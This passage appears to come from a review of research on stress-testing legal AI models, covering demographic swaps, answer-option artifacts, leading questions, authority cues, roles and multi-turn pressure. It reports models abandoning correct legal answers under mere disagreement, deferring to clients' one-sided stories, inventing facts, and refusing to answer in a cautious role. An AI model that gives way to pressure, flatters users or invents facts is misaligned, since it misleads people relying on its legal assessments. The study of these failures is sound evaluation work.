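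### Changing who the parties are

Judges should generally give the same sentence whether the defendant is a man or a woman, rich or poor. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested whether 16 models do so, using 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. They defined 65 attributes with a total of 161 values. Some concern the defendant or the victim, such as gender, ethnicity, wealth and household registration. Others concern the procedure, such as the level of the court, the judge's age, or whether the court broadcast the trial. For each attribute, they found the sentence in the judgment that stated it and replaced only that detail, producing 177,100 versions of the facts.

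They first counted how often the model's output changed when an attribute changed. With the temperature at 0, the average was over 15%. This figure overstates the effect of the attributes, because the researchers did not subtract the changes that occur even when the input stays the same. A prison term in months also has many more possible values than a verdict, so small random changes are more likely to be counted.

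The test for bias handles random variation better, because it looks for changes in a consistent direction. The researchers used a regression of this form:

ln(months in prison + 1) = effect of the attribute + effect of the individual case + error

The regression includes a term for the individual case, so it compares each case with other versions of itself. This keeps the seriousness of a robbery from being mistaken for harsh treatment of the group the case belongs to. With 96 attribute values tested for each model, about ten would pass a significance threshold of 0.1 by chance. The researchers therefore also calculated whether each model had more significant results than chance would explain. Of the 15 models, 14 did, although the calculation assumes that the 96 tests are independent.

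The effects often ran in the same direction as those earlier research had found in human courts. Where gender had a significant effect, models generally gave women shorter sentences. Where household registration had a significant effect, defendants registered in rural areas got longer ones. The defendant's wealth mattered in 10 of 13 models, and the victim's age in only one. Attributes of people had more effect than other attributes, and the level of the court and pretrial restrictions on the defendant were among the most influential. Some models also responded to sexual orientation, which Chinese judgments rarely mention, so they cannot have learned every bias from court records.

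A significant effect can still be small, and these counts do not show how many months an attribute adds to a sentence. The models' sentences also differed from the real ones by more than five years on average, so a lawyer would have reason to reject them even if they were unbiased.

Two correlations in the study make it harder to choose a fair model. Models with less consistent outputs showed fewer significant biases, probably because random variation hid them, so a model could pass a bias test because its outputs are inconsistent. Models that came closer to the courts' actual sentences showed more bias, as we would expect if they had learned the courts' habits along with the law. Size, release date and country of origin had no clear effect on bias. But most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not reason at length before answering, so the result may not apply to current frontier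 systems.

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) compared models directly with people. The halo effect, in which an irrelevant good quality such as high social status affects judgments of guilt or punishment, was smaller in the models. The virtuous victim effect, the tendency to see the victim of a wrong as a morally better person, was larger in the models. Results varied considerably between models and between runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 in particular sometimes refused to answer. The smaller halo effect is compatible with the findings on wealth in *LLMs on Trial*, since a bias can be detectable in models and still be weaker than in people.

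### When the law makes an attribute count

Like the bicycle thief's earlier conviction, a personal attribute can be material to one legal question and immaterial to another. Hu, Xue and colleagues therefore excluded some crimes when testing certain attributes. For example, they did not vary the defendant's occupation in cases of accepting bribes, because holding a public position can be part of the offence. Chen and colleagues likewise class "subject identity" as material when an offence requires it.

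| Attribute | Where it normally makes no difference | Where a rule can make it count |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Whether taking a bicycle is theft | An offence that only a public official can commit |
| Age | Whether a 30-year-old or a 50-year-old committed theft | A minimum age for criminal responsibility |
| Wealth | Whether the defendant is guilty | A fine calculated from the defendant's income |
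| Gender | The length of a prison term for theft | A rule that bars certain punishments during pregnancy |
| Earlier conviction | Which offence the present facts amount to | A longer sentence for repeat offenders |
| Level of the court | How serious the defendant's conduct was | A limit on the sentences that a lower court may impose |

Procedural attributes, such as the level of the court, are awkward to test because they carry information about the case. Higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so a model told only that a higher court is sitting could reasonably predict a long sentence. But the court's level is not a sound basis for judging what the sentence should be, because it does not make the defendant's conduct any worse. A tester should tell the model whether to predict or judge, since "What sentence did the court impose?" and "What sentence does the law support?" can have different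 correct answers.

The swap can also introduce a contradiction. If the tester turns a farm worker into a company director but leaves his daily wage elsewhere in the facts, the model may respond to the inconsistency instead of the change in status. Someone therefore has to read the whole edited case, even if software has replaced the right sentence.

The defendant's past is a good test of these distinctions. Hu and colleagues added a sentence saying that the defendant had previously committed a similar crime, which was one of the wrong answer options. They claim that past crimes have no effect on the current judgment under Chinese criminal law. This overlooks the rules on repeat offenders, but the claim holds here because the models chose only the charge. The relative fall in accuracy was 2% to 8% for four of the models and 36% for Llama 3, which dropped from 67.9% to 43.2%.

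Llama 3 scored almost the same (43.0%) after the researchers added the statutory elements of a similar crime. It probably chose whichever charge the added text suggested, as it seemed to do with the wrong provision, rather than misunderstanding recidivism.

Most of this research concerns criminal punishment. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026) is an exception. It uses a shared-parenting scenario in Czech family law and describes its evidence as preliminary. Courts often have to assess the parties' circumstances in custody disputes, so deciding which personal details are immaterial will be harder than in a theft case.

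### What the answer options give away

The tests on synonyms, padding and past crimes used multiple-choice questions, in which the answer options can help a model as much as the facts do. Molfetta and colleagues examined this separately from their tests with altered EU acts. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B three sets of law questions from MMLU, a widely used general benchmark, in several formats and without supporting documents.

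Four of the changes moved neither model's average accuracy by more than 6.3 points: using Roman numerals instead of letters, removing the labels, always putting the correct answer last, and asking the model to name the three wrong options instead of the right one. The other two changes had much larger effects.

| Law questions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard format | 87.3% | 77.6% |
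| Correct option replaced by "None of the provided options is correct" | 51.8% | 46.4% |
| Options shown without the question | 65.4% | 59.8% |

In the second row, the correct answer is missing from the list, and a model that works out the answer from the law should notice this. Both models instead often picked one of the wrong options, and lost 35.5 and 31.2 points. A client can create the same situation by accident, for example if the tenant asks whether her claim belongs under the section on rent arrears or the section on repairs when it belongs under neither.

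Weak legal knowledge probably does not explain the whole loss. Exam writers often include "none of these" as a wrong option, so a model may have learned to avoid it. Some law questions also ask for the best argument or the most likely outcome. If the tester deletes the best of four arguments, the next best may be defensible, and marking it wrong is harsh. The models also lost 29.0 and 19.4 points on comparable medical questions, so the weakness was greater in law but not confined to it.

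In the options-only test, both models got about 60% or more right without seeing the question, compared with 25% for random guessing. On international law, Gemini scored 84.3% this way and 90.1% with the question. Molfetta and colleagues attribute this to patterns in the options, such as a correct answer that is worded more carefully than the others. The models may also have recognised the options from their training text, since MMLU has been public for years, and neither explanation involves applying law to facts.

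They combine two of the formats in a fourth index:

Artifact Exploitation Index: AEI = max(0, INC − NP) ÷ (1 − NP)

INC is accuracy when the model must name the wrong options, and NP is accuracy when "none" is correct. If a model scores 80% on INC and 50% on NP, its index is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%. Molfetta and colleagues interpret a high index as reliance on the options instead of the question. But a model that knows the law and avoids answering "none" would also have a high index, so options-only accuracy is more direct evidence of that reliance.

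This result means that a model can score highly on such a benchmark with much less legal reasoning than the score suggests. The difference between 87.3 and 65.4 does not show that Gemini knew the law for only 22% of the questions, because it may also know answers that it could have guessed. In a robustness test, a model that gets its answer from the options does not need the facts, so synonyms, irrelevant details and a change of gender will not change its answer, and it will look robust for the wrong reason. To detect this, testers can run the model on the options alone and report separately on the questions it answers correctly only when it has the facts.

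## Changing the framing of the question and adding opinions

The tests in this group keep the rule and the facts the same but push the model towards a conclusion. In a single prompt, a tester can ask a leading question, add a slanted premise or quote someone's opinion. Some experiments found that this pressure had no effect, while in another it changed every verdict. Much of that difference comes from how the researchers designed the tests.

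### One contract question, five wordings

Suppose a café orders an espresso machine for delivery on 30 June. Under the contract, the café may cancel by written notice that reaches the seller at least 14 days before delivery. The café's email reaches the seller on 20 June. The last day for notice was 16 June, so the cancellation is invalid.

| Device | Wording | How it pushes |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Was the cancellation valid or invalid?" | It offers both answers equally. |
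| Leading question | "The cancellation was valid, wasn't it?" | It names one answer and invites agreement. |
| Slanted premise | "Given that the café took care to cancel in writing before delivery, was the cancellation valid or invalid?" | It mentions the condition that the café met and leaves out the one it missed. |
| Authority cue | "An experienced contract lawyer considers the cancellation valid. Was it valid or invalid?" | It reports a conclusion without a reason. |
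| Slanted premise and leading question | "Given that the café took care to cancel in writing before delivery, the cancellation was valid, wasn't it?" | It combines the two. |

The slanted premise is true. Stating that the notice arrived in time would make it a false premise, and stating that the seller had agreed to accept late notice would add a material fact.

The tester should also suggest the opposite answer, for example by asking "The cancellation was invalid, wasn't it?" A model that agrees with every suggestion will answer this version correctly, so the tester can detect that tendency only by comparing its answers to the two versions.

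### Leading questions and slanted premises

In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested these devices systematically. Their benchmark has 294 legal texts from LegalBench. In 200, someone describes a problem and the model must classify it as a matter of consumer law, courts, employment or torts (harm done to another person). In the other 94, the model must decide whether a piece of evidence is hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof that its content is true. The benchmark also covers 200 texts on personal finance, 100 medical cases and 162 simulated tasks for a household robot.

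The researchers framed each question at three levels. At the root level, the question names a possible answer. At the propositional level, it comes with a premise that favours an answer. The global level combines the two, as in the last row of the table about the café. At each level, some versions favour the correct answer and others favour a wrong one. A language model drafted the wordings, and legal practitioners approved them and determined the correct answers to the legal questions.

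Nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters answered the questions. The table shows the accuracy of six of them on the multiple-choice questions, where each model had to pick one of four options. With neutral wording, all nine scored between 55% and 62%.

| Model | Question names the correct option | Question names a wrong option | Premise favours a wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 87.9% | 27.5% | 85.2% |
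| Gemma 3 4B | 89.5% | 29.3% | 78.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.6% | 47.7% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 34.3% | 76.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 70.3% | 55.0% | 68.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 61.0% | 67.4% |

The leading question had a large effect on the small models. Mistral 7B was 60 percentage points more accurate when the question named the correct option than when it named a wrong one. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was only 6 points. A model that follows hints less often also gains less from correct ones, so the larger model's lower score in the first column is not a weakness.

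In the last column, all nine models scored higher with a premise that favours a wrong option than with the neutral question, although such a premise should lower accuracy. The published templates offer a possible reason. At this level, the question still names the correct option and only the premise favours another, so the models may simply have followed the question. Kim and colleagues describe models as more robust to slanted premises than to leading questions, but a fair test would put the slanted premise before a neutral question, as in the café example.

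These figures combine law with finance and medicine, and there are no separate accuracies for law. Legal texts make up 40% of the texts in the multiple-choice part and half of those in the yes-or-no part. The robot tasks have separate results, from a different model, GPT-4.1 mini. It completed 58% of a task on average when the instruction included a purpose that fitted the task, and 53% when the purpose didn't fit.

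Some of the legal labels are open to dispute. In one text, a customer wants to bring a small claim against a national chain whose local branch has closed, and asks which office to sue. The benchmark counts "courts" as correct and "consumer" as wrong. But its definition of consumer matters includes small claims about the quality of a service, so a lawyer might accept both.

Kim and colleagues distinguish framing from sycophancy, arguing that a framed question leads the model to reason from a false assumption, without social pressure. Their results can't separate the two, because a user who writes "This is a consumer question, right?" also reveals what they believe. The models were also limited to answers of a few words, so they gave no reasoning to inspect.

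### Why accurate models can still be inconsistent

A model's accuracy on each wording of a set of questions doesn't show whether its answers depend on the wording. Suppose a model answers 100 contract questions in three wordings and gets 90 right in each. It could miss the same ten questions every time, in which case it is right on 90 however the user asks. But if it misses a different ten each time, it is right in all three wordings on only 70.

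Kim and colleagues therefore also report strict accuracy, which counts a text only if the model answers every version of its question correctly. On the multiple-choice questions, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 27B had almost the same average accuracy, at 59.7% and 58.4%. But Phi-4 answered every version correctly for 35.2% of the texts, compared with 14.2% for Gemma.

Each text had about 33 multiple-choice versions. If errors were spread randomly across them, a model would have answered every version correctly for almost no texts. The actual share was far higher, so the errors are concentrated in certain texts. A model handles some texts correctly in any wording, while on others its answer depends heavily on how the user asks.

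In the yes-or-no part, strict accuracy was zero for all nine models. This is the only result we can apply to law separately, because if no text in the combined set passed, no legal text did either. However, a model could score zero while answering most versions correctly, because each text had about 63 yes-or-no versions and a single error was enough to fail it.

Still, the models also did badly on single questions. Their average accuracy was 52% to 61%, while always answering "yes" would have scored 50%. In an example from the paper, the model answered "yes" both when asked whether the small claim was a courts question and when asked "This is not a courts question, correct?" Trouble with negation probably explains part of the failure, as with the insurance questions tested by Purushothama and colleagues.

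### Opinions from a pupil to a judge

In an early test of adding opinions, Hu and colleagues appended a sentence to the facts of their Chinese criminal cases. It said that a pupil, layperson, law student, lawyer or judge thought the defendant had committed a particular crime, which was always one of the wrong options. The table shows accuracy on LEVEN, with the column labels as published.

| Model | No opinion | Pupil | Layperson | Law student | Lawyer | Judge |
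|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 | 77.7% | 71.1% | 70.8% | 64.5% | 61.0% | 62.7% |
| ChatGLM3 | 73.4% | 64.2% | 60.1% | 57.6% | 49.7% | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.1% | 54.7% | 54.9% | 51.4% | 52.8% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 | 67.9% | 42.3% | 41.0% | 40.7% | 38.8% | 37.9% |
| Farui | 84.9% | 74.3% | 74.8% | 67.6% | 66.0% | 55.5% |

The last two columns may be the wrong way round. In the list of templates, the entry labelled "judge" reads "A lawyer thought...", and the entry labelled "lawyer" reads "A judge thought...". If the researchers ran the templates as printed, the two columns need swapping, but the results are correct as shown if the list merely has a misprint. We therefore can't tell whether a judge's opinion did more harm than a lawyer's. All five models did worse with a law student's opinion than with a layperson's, and that comparison doesn't depend on the uncertain labels.

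The pupil serves as a control because a child's opinion on a criminal charge has no authority. Llama 3's score fell 25.6 points when the opinion came from a pupil and at most 4.4 points more when it came from a lawyer or judge, so most of the loss came from the wrong crime being named. It had scored almost the same when the researchers gave the defendant a criminal past. The score of Farui, the legal model, fell 10.6 points with the pupil and up to 18.8 points more with the legal professionals, so status affected it much more.

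The researchers also moved the opinion to different places in the prompt. It misled the models most at the beginning and the end, and least in the middle. They never tested a correct opinion, so we don't know whether the models trusted judges more or were easier to mislead with a judge's name.

In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested both correct and incorrect opinions, but on general knowledge instead of law. They gave 14 open models about 42,000 factual questions and varied how the user expressed an opinion. Users who called themselves experts had about the same influence as users who said they were not, and accuracy differed by at most 2 points. An unnamed outside expert had more influence. A wrong answer attributed to "an expert in this area" lowered accuracy by 16 points, more than any other wording except one. Legal authority cues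 usually take this form, since the user quotes someone else.

The wording "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" had the largest effect, a fall of 29 points. Seo and colleagues interpret this as the influence of an opinion shared between user and model. But X is the literal answer to that question, so some of the models may simply have answered it as worded. Larger models followed wrong opinions less often. In most model families, they were also more likely to correct their own mistakes when the user supplied the right answer, but not when the user supplied a wrong one.

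### Authority, framing and translation in Indian appeals

Newer models can also change their verdicts when someone adds an opinion. *AFL-Law* (2026) used 100 Indian Supreme Court cases and five model conditions: Llama 4, Grok 4-3, Grok 4-20-R, and GPT-5.4 at two levels of reasoning effort. The model first gave a verdict as a neutral judge. The test then measured how often that verdict changed after a legally irrelevant expert cue or persuasive framing favoured one side.

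The expert cue changed 37% of Grok 4-3's verdicts and 33% of Llama 4's. Framing changed all 100 of Grok 4-20-R's verdicts. GPT-5.4's verdicts changed in 71% of cases at lower effort and 76% at higher effort.

These rates count every changed verdict, whether or not the new verdict was wrong. Some of the changes may have corrected a mistake, which a tester could check against the court's own decision. Others might have happened without the cue. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that models sometimes name a different winner when given the same appeal again.

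A 100% rate of changed verdicts depends heavily on the framing text. A framing that favours the side that already won gives the model no reason to change its verdict. The tester must therefore have either framed every case against the first verdict, or framed each case once for each side and counted a change under either framing. The second method also gives random variation two chances to be counted as an effect of framing.

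A persuasive retelling of an appeal can easily become a material change. If the appellant's version leaves out the evidence the respondent relies on, the model no longer has the same facts. If the prompt tells the model to argue the appellant's case, a verdict for the appellant may only show that the model followed the instruction. To rule out such changes, a lawyer who sees only the framed version should still reach the original verdict. Without this check, 100% is an upper limit on the distortion that framing caused in these cases.

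*AFL-Law* concludes that more reasoning made GPT-5.4 more sensitive to framing, but the evidence is thin because the difference is five cases out of 100. Even if only those five cases differed between the two settings, all in the same direction, chance would produce a result this one-sided about one time in 16. The result is better evidence that extra reasoning did not fix the model's sensitivity to framing.

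The form of the reasoning may matter more than the amount. *Entropy Jurisprudence* measured how reliably models follow a stated rule and found that the wording of the prompt could change how often they did so by up to 72.5 percentage points. Llama 3 followed the rule in 82.5% of trials when the prompt used numbered steps, but in only 22.5% when it asked for an explicit chain of thought.

*AFL-Law* also translated the cases from English into Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. The models' verdicts were more stable under translation than under framing, though unevenly. With more reasoning, GPT-5.4's verdicts in Chinese and Spanish became more consistent with its English ones, but its Hindi verdicts did not. A correct translation is an immaterial change, but the choice of one verb can turn a duty into a discretion, as the Quebec statutes showed. A bilingual lawyer therefore has to check the translation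 before anyone attributes a changed verdict to model error. The English verdict is only a reference point, and the Hindi verdict may be the better one.

### Precedent and sympathy before human and artificial judges

Other experiments suggest that models are harder to sway than people. The comparison starts with *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), in which US federal judges had 55 minutes to decide a slightly altered version of a real appeal from an international tribunal. The briefs focused on one easily understood legal issue. In some versions a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision, and in others it didn't. The researchers separately varied legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant. A summary quoted in *Decision-making* (Bownds, 2017) reports that the precedent had no detectable effect, while the defendant's characteristics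 had a large one.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and found the reverse. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but a sympathetic portrait of the defendant, who was accused of war crimes, did not. Law students in the same experiment had behaved much like the model.

Posner and Saran then tried to make the model decide more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in another prompt told it to consider sympathy. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and Posner and Saran edited, reports that the model acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

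By the standard of the paired test, GPT-4o passed both parts, because it ignored the immaterial change and responded to the change in the law. Posner and Saran do not regard this as a clear success, because they think experienced judges may be right to depart from strict rules that lead to injustice. They also leave open how closely anyone should follow a weak precedent. The red team's standard is easier to defend when the question is whether a conviction was lawful than when a judge has discretion over the sentence.

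The evidence about human judges is less certain than it first appears. The original experiment had 31 judges by Posner and Saran's count, so each comparison was between groups of about 15 and 16. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, tested 61 federal judges on a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy influenced the decisions and at best weak evidence that the law did. Both experiments suggest that judges follow the law less closely than expected, but only the first suggests that sympathy influences them instead.

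University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on a public lecture in April 2026 in which Posner described a further experiment. Human judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made legal or factual mistakes, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without error. Posner also warned that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision.

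### How the designs could produce opposite results

A sympathetic defendant did not change GPT-4o's decisions in one experiment, while GPT-5.4, a later model from the same developer, changed at least 71% of its verdicts after persuasive framing in another. These findings are compatible because the experiments applied different kinds of pressure. Sympathy for a defendant is no reason to read the precedent differently, whereas a framing that favours one side of an appeal can address the disputed issue by emphasising some arguments and playing down others. In the café example, a remark that the owner is a widow is the first kind of pressure, and the premise about the written notice is the second.

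The difficulty of the cases matters too. Posner and Saran used one appeal with a single clear issue. Supreme Court cases are often close, and a small change to the prompt can change a verdict when the model is nearly undecided, as Huang and Zhang found on moral questions.

The two experiments also measure change differently. The sympathy experiment compares the share of decisions for the defendant with and without the sympathetic portrait, while *AFL-Law* counts each verdict that changes. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in the share but not in the count, so the share is better for isolating a consistent bias and the count is better for showing how many parties would get a different verdict.

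Finally, an experiment with only one case may not show whether sympathy can affect a model's decisions. If the precedent is so clear that the model decides the same way on every run, even a stronger emotional appeal might not change its decision. The same model could be quite open to sympathy in a case where the law is balanced. A tester could check this by applying both kinds of pressure to one model on the same set of easy and difficult cases, and rerunning the neutral prompt for comparison.

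### Roles, advocacy and distortion

Many legal prompts assign the model a role, such as judge, adviser or counsel for one side. A role can legitimately change the output, because it changes the task. Someone who asks for a letter on behalf of a café wants an argument for the café, so a balanced judgment would be the wrong output. But the role does not change the facts of the case, such as the date on which an email arrived.

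| Task for the café's lawyer | Legitimate advocacy | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to the seller | It stresses that the seller lost nothing by the four days' delay and proposes a settlement. | It says that the notice arrived on 16 June. |
| Confidential advice to the café | It recommends a settlement because the notice was late. | It tells the café that the cancellation was valid. |
| Summary of the contract | It begins with the cancellation clause, which matters most to the café. | It leaves out the 14-day limit. |
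| Argument in court | It argues for a generous reading of the clause. | It supports that reading with an invented judgment. |

To compare roles fairly, a tester should give the model each one in turn and ask for a confidential assessment of who would win, rather than count the difference between a judge's verdict and an advocate's letter as a flip. Counsel for the café and counsel for the seller may write opposite letters, but they should give their clients the same assessment. For summaries, the tester can list the material facts in advance and check that each version includes them, in any order.

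Roles can also affect whether the model answers. A model told to act as a cautious legal information service might refer the café to a lawyer instead of answering, even though the prompt includes the clause and both dates. The tester should therefore report refusals separately for each role.

A party's own statement needs similar care because it can contain both an emotional appeal and a legal defence. Wu notes that defendants in an earlier court simulation mostly repeated that they were sorry, and instead chose controversial cases in which defendants could make claims that might affect the verdict. For example, a man who broke into a shop because someone was chasing him may plead necessity, and the jury must then decide whether he was in immediate danger. A model that acquits him after he mentions the chase may have accepted a valid defence, whereas one that acquits him because he says he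 is sorry has wrongly based its verdict on remorse.

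## Pressing the model over several turns

A user who dislikes an answer can object to it. Suppose a model tells the café owner that her cancellation was invalid because the seller received her notice four days late. She replies, "I don't agree," and then, "I'm a lawyer, and that's wrong." Neither message changes the contract or the dates, so the model should keep its answer.

Her second message resembles an authority cue in a single prompt, but the model now reads it after its own answer, and having already answered normally makes a model less likely to change its position. Huang and Zhang replayed moral questions with planted verdicts that a model had reached in only a minority of its own runs. When nobody objected, models moved away from a verdict given without reasons about half as often as fresh answers would have differed from it, and from a verdict given with reasons about 40% as often.

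The reasons helped much less once the user objected. When the planted verdict was the one the model usually gave, adding its reasons reduced the effect of an opposing opinion by only 3.1 percentage points on average. Filler text of the same length, with claims of careful thought but no argument, produced much of the same reduction.

### Plain disagreement and claims of expertise

*Resistant to Lawyers, Defeated by Disagreement*, an ICML 2026 machine-learning paper, tests this kind of pressure in law. It defines legal sycophancy as unstable answers under pressure that has rhetorical force but no legal support. Its 180 questions, mostly about US law, come from LegalBench, new questions in the style of the Multistate Bar Examination, invented adversarial scenarios, and a collection of contract clauses. The test has three phases, which appear to be a first answer, separate challenges to that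 answer, and a sequence of challenges.

In the second phase's 6,305 valid interactions, models abandoned initially correct answers 62.1% of the time. The 62.1% includes any answers that would have changed if the user had merely asked again. On questions with four options, models adopted the wrong answer the tester had suggested 49.6% of the time. At least about half of the changed answers therefore went to the suggested option, compared with a third if the models had picked among the wrong options at random. This means the models were mostly following the user's suggestion, not just becoming less certain.

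The model that best resisted users' claims to be an attorney gave way on 70.7% of items when the user simply disagreed. A test that used only professional credentials would have rated it highly.

The paper's Legal Sycophancy Index combines results from different kinds of pressure, with weight on claims of authority, and a lower score is meant to indicate a safer model. Scores ranged from 0.1737 to 0.7789, while first-turn accuracy ranged only from 60.0% to 68.9%, so accuracy is a poor guide to how a model will respond to an objection. But the model with the second-lowest index, supposedly the second-safest, also had the second-lowest Sequential Survival Rate, the share of items on which a model keeps its answer through the whole sequence. It did so on fewer than 7% of items, or at most 12 questions if the sequence covered all 180. It abandoned most of its correct answers after ordinary disagreement,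 before the user claimed any credentials.

Huang and Zhang found a similar split on moral questions, though they divided the pressure differently. Some users stated the opposite opinion, and others disputed the answer without stating one. The models' rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01, so a model's resistance to one kind of objection is poor evidence of its resistance to another. GPT-5 mini's flip rate rose by 38.1 points when the user stated a fairly confident opinion, but by only 4.7 points when the user mildly disputed the answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points.

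### Why a series of objections can reverse a ranking

Even a modest loss at each turn can leave few correct answers after several turns. The table starts with 100 correct answers and shows how many are left if each objection overturns a fixed share of those that remain.

| Objections so far | 10% lost each time | 20% lost each time | 40% lost each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 80 | 60 |
| 3 | 73 | 51 | 22 |
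| 5 | 59 | 33 | 8 |
| 10 | 35 | 11 | 1 |

The calculation assumes that objections act independently, so the model is as likely to abandon a correct answer at the fifth objection as at the first. It also assumes that the model never returns to a correct answer it has abandoned. On these assumptions, a model that gave way 62.1% of the time would keep only about 5% of its correct answers after three objections. A survival rate below 7% can therefore occur even if the model does not become more likely to give way as the conversation continues.

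Independence is unlikely to hold exactly, because some answers are much more fragile than others. Suppose each objection has a 40% chance of overturning any answer in one half of the 100, and no chance of overturning any in the other half. The first objection still overturns 20, but after ten objections about 50 remain instead of 11. Repeated pressure may also make a model more likely to give in, which would leave fewer answers than the table shows. A tester therefore has to run the whole sequence instead of multiplying the results of separate challenges.

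The same arithmetic can reverse a ranking of models. Model A abandons 10% of its correct answers when the user claims to be a lawyer and 70% when the user simply disagrees. Model B abandons 40% in both situations. On an index that gives the lawyer's claim 80% of the weight, A scores 0.22 and B scores 0.40, so A looks safer. But if the user tries both, again assuming independence, A keeps only 27% of its correct answers and B keeps 36%, because A loses so many to plain disagreement.

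The effect of one kind of pressure may also change when it is repeated. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that process both images and text, and found that appeals to authority had more effect than social pressure in a single turn, but less over several turns. None of the questions were legal, but the result suggests that a model's response to the first objection may not predict how it will respond later in a long conversation.

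Another difficulty is that many tests make each objection stronger than the last. SycEval, a benchmark of mathematical and medical questions, begins with a plain contradiction, then adds a claim of expertise, a justification and an invented citation in turn. Each rebuttal repeats the earlier material, so the last contains all four elements (*FIGS*, 2026). *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, notes that the benchmark varies the timing of the objection as well as its strength. In law, the last two steps also change what is being tested, because a justification may contain a real legal argument and an invented judgment tests whether the model accepts false authority. A red team that wants to measure only the effect of pressure should therefore stop after the claim of expertise.

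An answer's survival can also mean different things. Suppose the model tells the café owner that the cancellation was invalid, concedes after her second objection and returns to its first answer after the third. Its final answer is right, but she may have stopped reading after the concession. SYCON Bench (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) separately records how soon a model first conforms to the user ("Turn of Flip") and how often it shifts its stance ("Number of Flip"). *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (Kim, Luo and colleagues) instead measures resistance at every turn of a medical conversation.

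*SPINE* (2026) counts a collapse only if the model stated the correct position in its first response. Models that resisted pressure better were also more likely to recover after a partial concession. Models held out better against unethical requests than against false factual premises. *SPINE* attributes this to developers training models not to endorse stereotypes, with no equivalent training for defending a correct fact against a persistent user. If so, there is little reason to expect a model that stays firm against harmful requests to be as firm in defending a correct legal fact, such as a 14-day notice period.

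### Simulated clients with a one-sided story

Clients often press a view without openly disagreeing, for example by answering every question in terms of their own theory of the case. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree*, a post about chatbots and legal advice, describes sycophancy as helping to turn an explanation into an endorsement.

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulates legal consultations using 461 published court cases, 264 from China and 197 from US federal courts. A language model first separated what the parties had claimed from what the court had accepted and why. Twenty-five legal experts then corrected this material and rewrote it as 5,532 pairs of statements. Each pair gives the client's belief, in everyday language, and the court's finding. The two conflict in 3,800 pairs.

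Another language model plays the client and knows only the client's beliefs. The model under test acts as the lawyer and can ask questions for up to ten turns before it writes a memo analysing the case. A panel of three models then compares the conversation and memo with both versions of the facts. The experts checked that the lawyer could discover or reasonably infer each correction from facts that were not in dispute.

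In one case, a factory worker left hospital after an accident and signed a settlement for 4,000 yuan the same day. The worker believed the factory's pressure made the agreement invalid. The appeal court found that it was not invalid but revoked it as grossly unfair. The worker had signed before any disability assessment, without knowing that the employer had already applied for official recognition of the injury, and for far less than the statutory benefits. Olmo-3-32B-Think's memo instead treated invalidity as a key issue and misstated the settlement as 40,000 yuan.

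These errors are different because the invalidity theory came from the client and the wrong amount did not. DLawBench uses three measures to separate them. Fact Coverage is the share of the facts the model collected. Fact Resolution measures whether the model then handled those facts correctly in the memo, for example by correcting the client's version or marking it as unproven. High coverage with low resolution suggests the model adopted the client's story. Fidelity measures whether the consultation supports the memo's claims, so a low score suggests the model invented support.

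In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 adopted the client's story without inventing anything. It scored 0.95 for coverage and a perfect 1 for Fidelity, but only 0.10 for Fact Resolution. It had analysed the claim as unpaid wages, as the client wanted, without first checking whether the contract or company policy entitled the client to the bonus. In another case, about a child's photograph in an online report, the client gave short, evasive answers. Kimi-K2.6 filled the gaps itself by treating the report as fabricated and the photograph as identifiable.

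The table gives overall scores for six of the 26 models. "Inquiry" measures how thoroughly the model asked the questions the experts had specified, and "Issues resolved" measures how fully its memo addressed the required legal points.

| Model | Fact Coverage | Inquiry | Fact Resolution | Issues resolved | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.837 | 0.576 | 0.583 | 0.541 | 0.934 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.732 | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.425 | 0.841 |
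| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.730 | 0.355 | 0.531 | 0.348 | 0.873 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.766 | 0.360 | 0.504 | 0.331 | 0.884 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.805 | 0.386 | 0.441 | 0.257 | 0.741 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.202 | 0.095 | 0.102 | 0.050 | 0.268 |

GPT-5.5 ranked first, with an average of 0.562 for facts and issues resolved. Grok 4.1 Fast comes closest to the pattern of concern, since it covered more facts than all but two models but resolved far fewer of them. Only three models had lower Fidelity. LegalOne-8B, a small model specialised in law, came last on every measure. The models tested were current in May 2026, and later ones may do better.

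The gap between coverage and resolution is only a rough sign of sycophancy. GPT-5.5 resolved more facts than Claude Opus 4.7, but its gap is wider (25 points versus 20) because it had also collected more. A model may also leave a client's theory uncorrected because it lacks the relevant legal knowledge. To distinguish this from deference, a tester could have the opposing party consult the same model, since court records usually contain both accounts. If the model predicted a win for each side, lack of knowledge alone would be a poor explanation.

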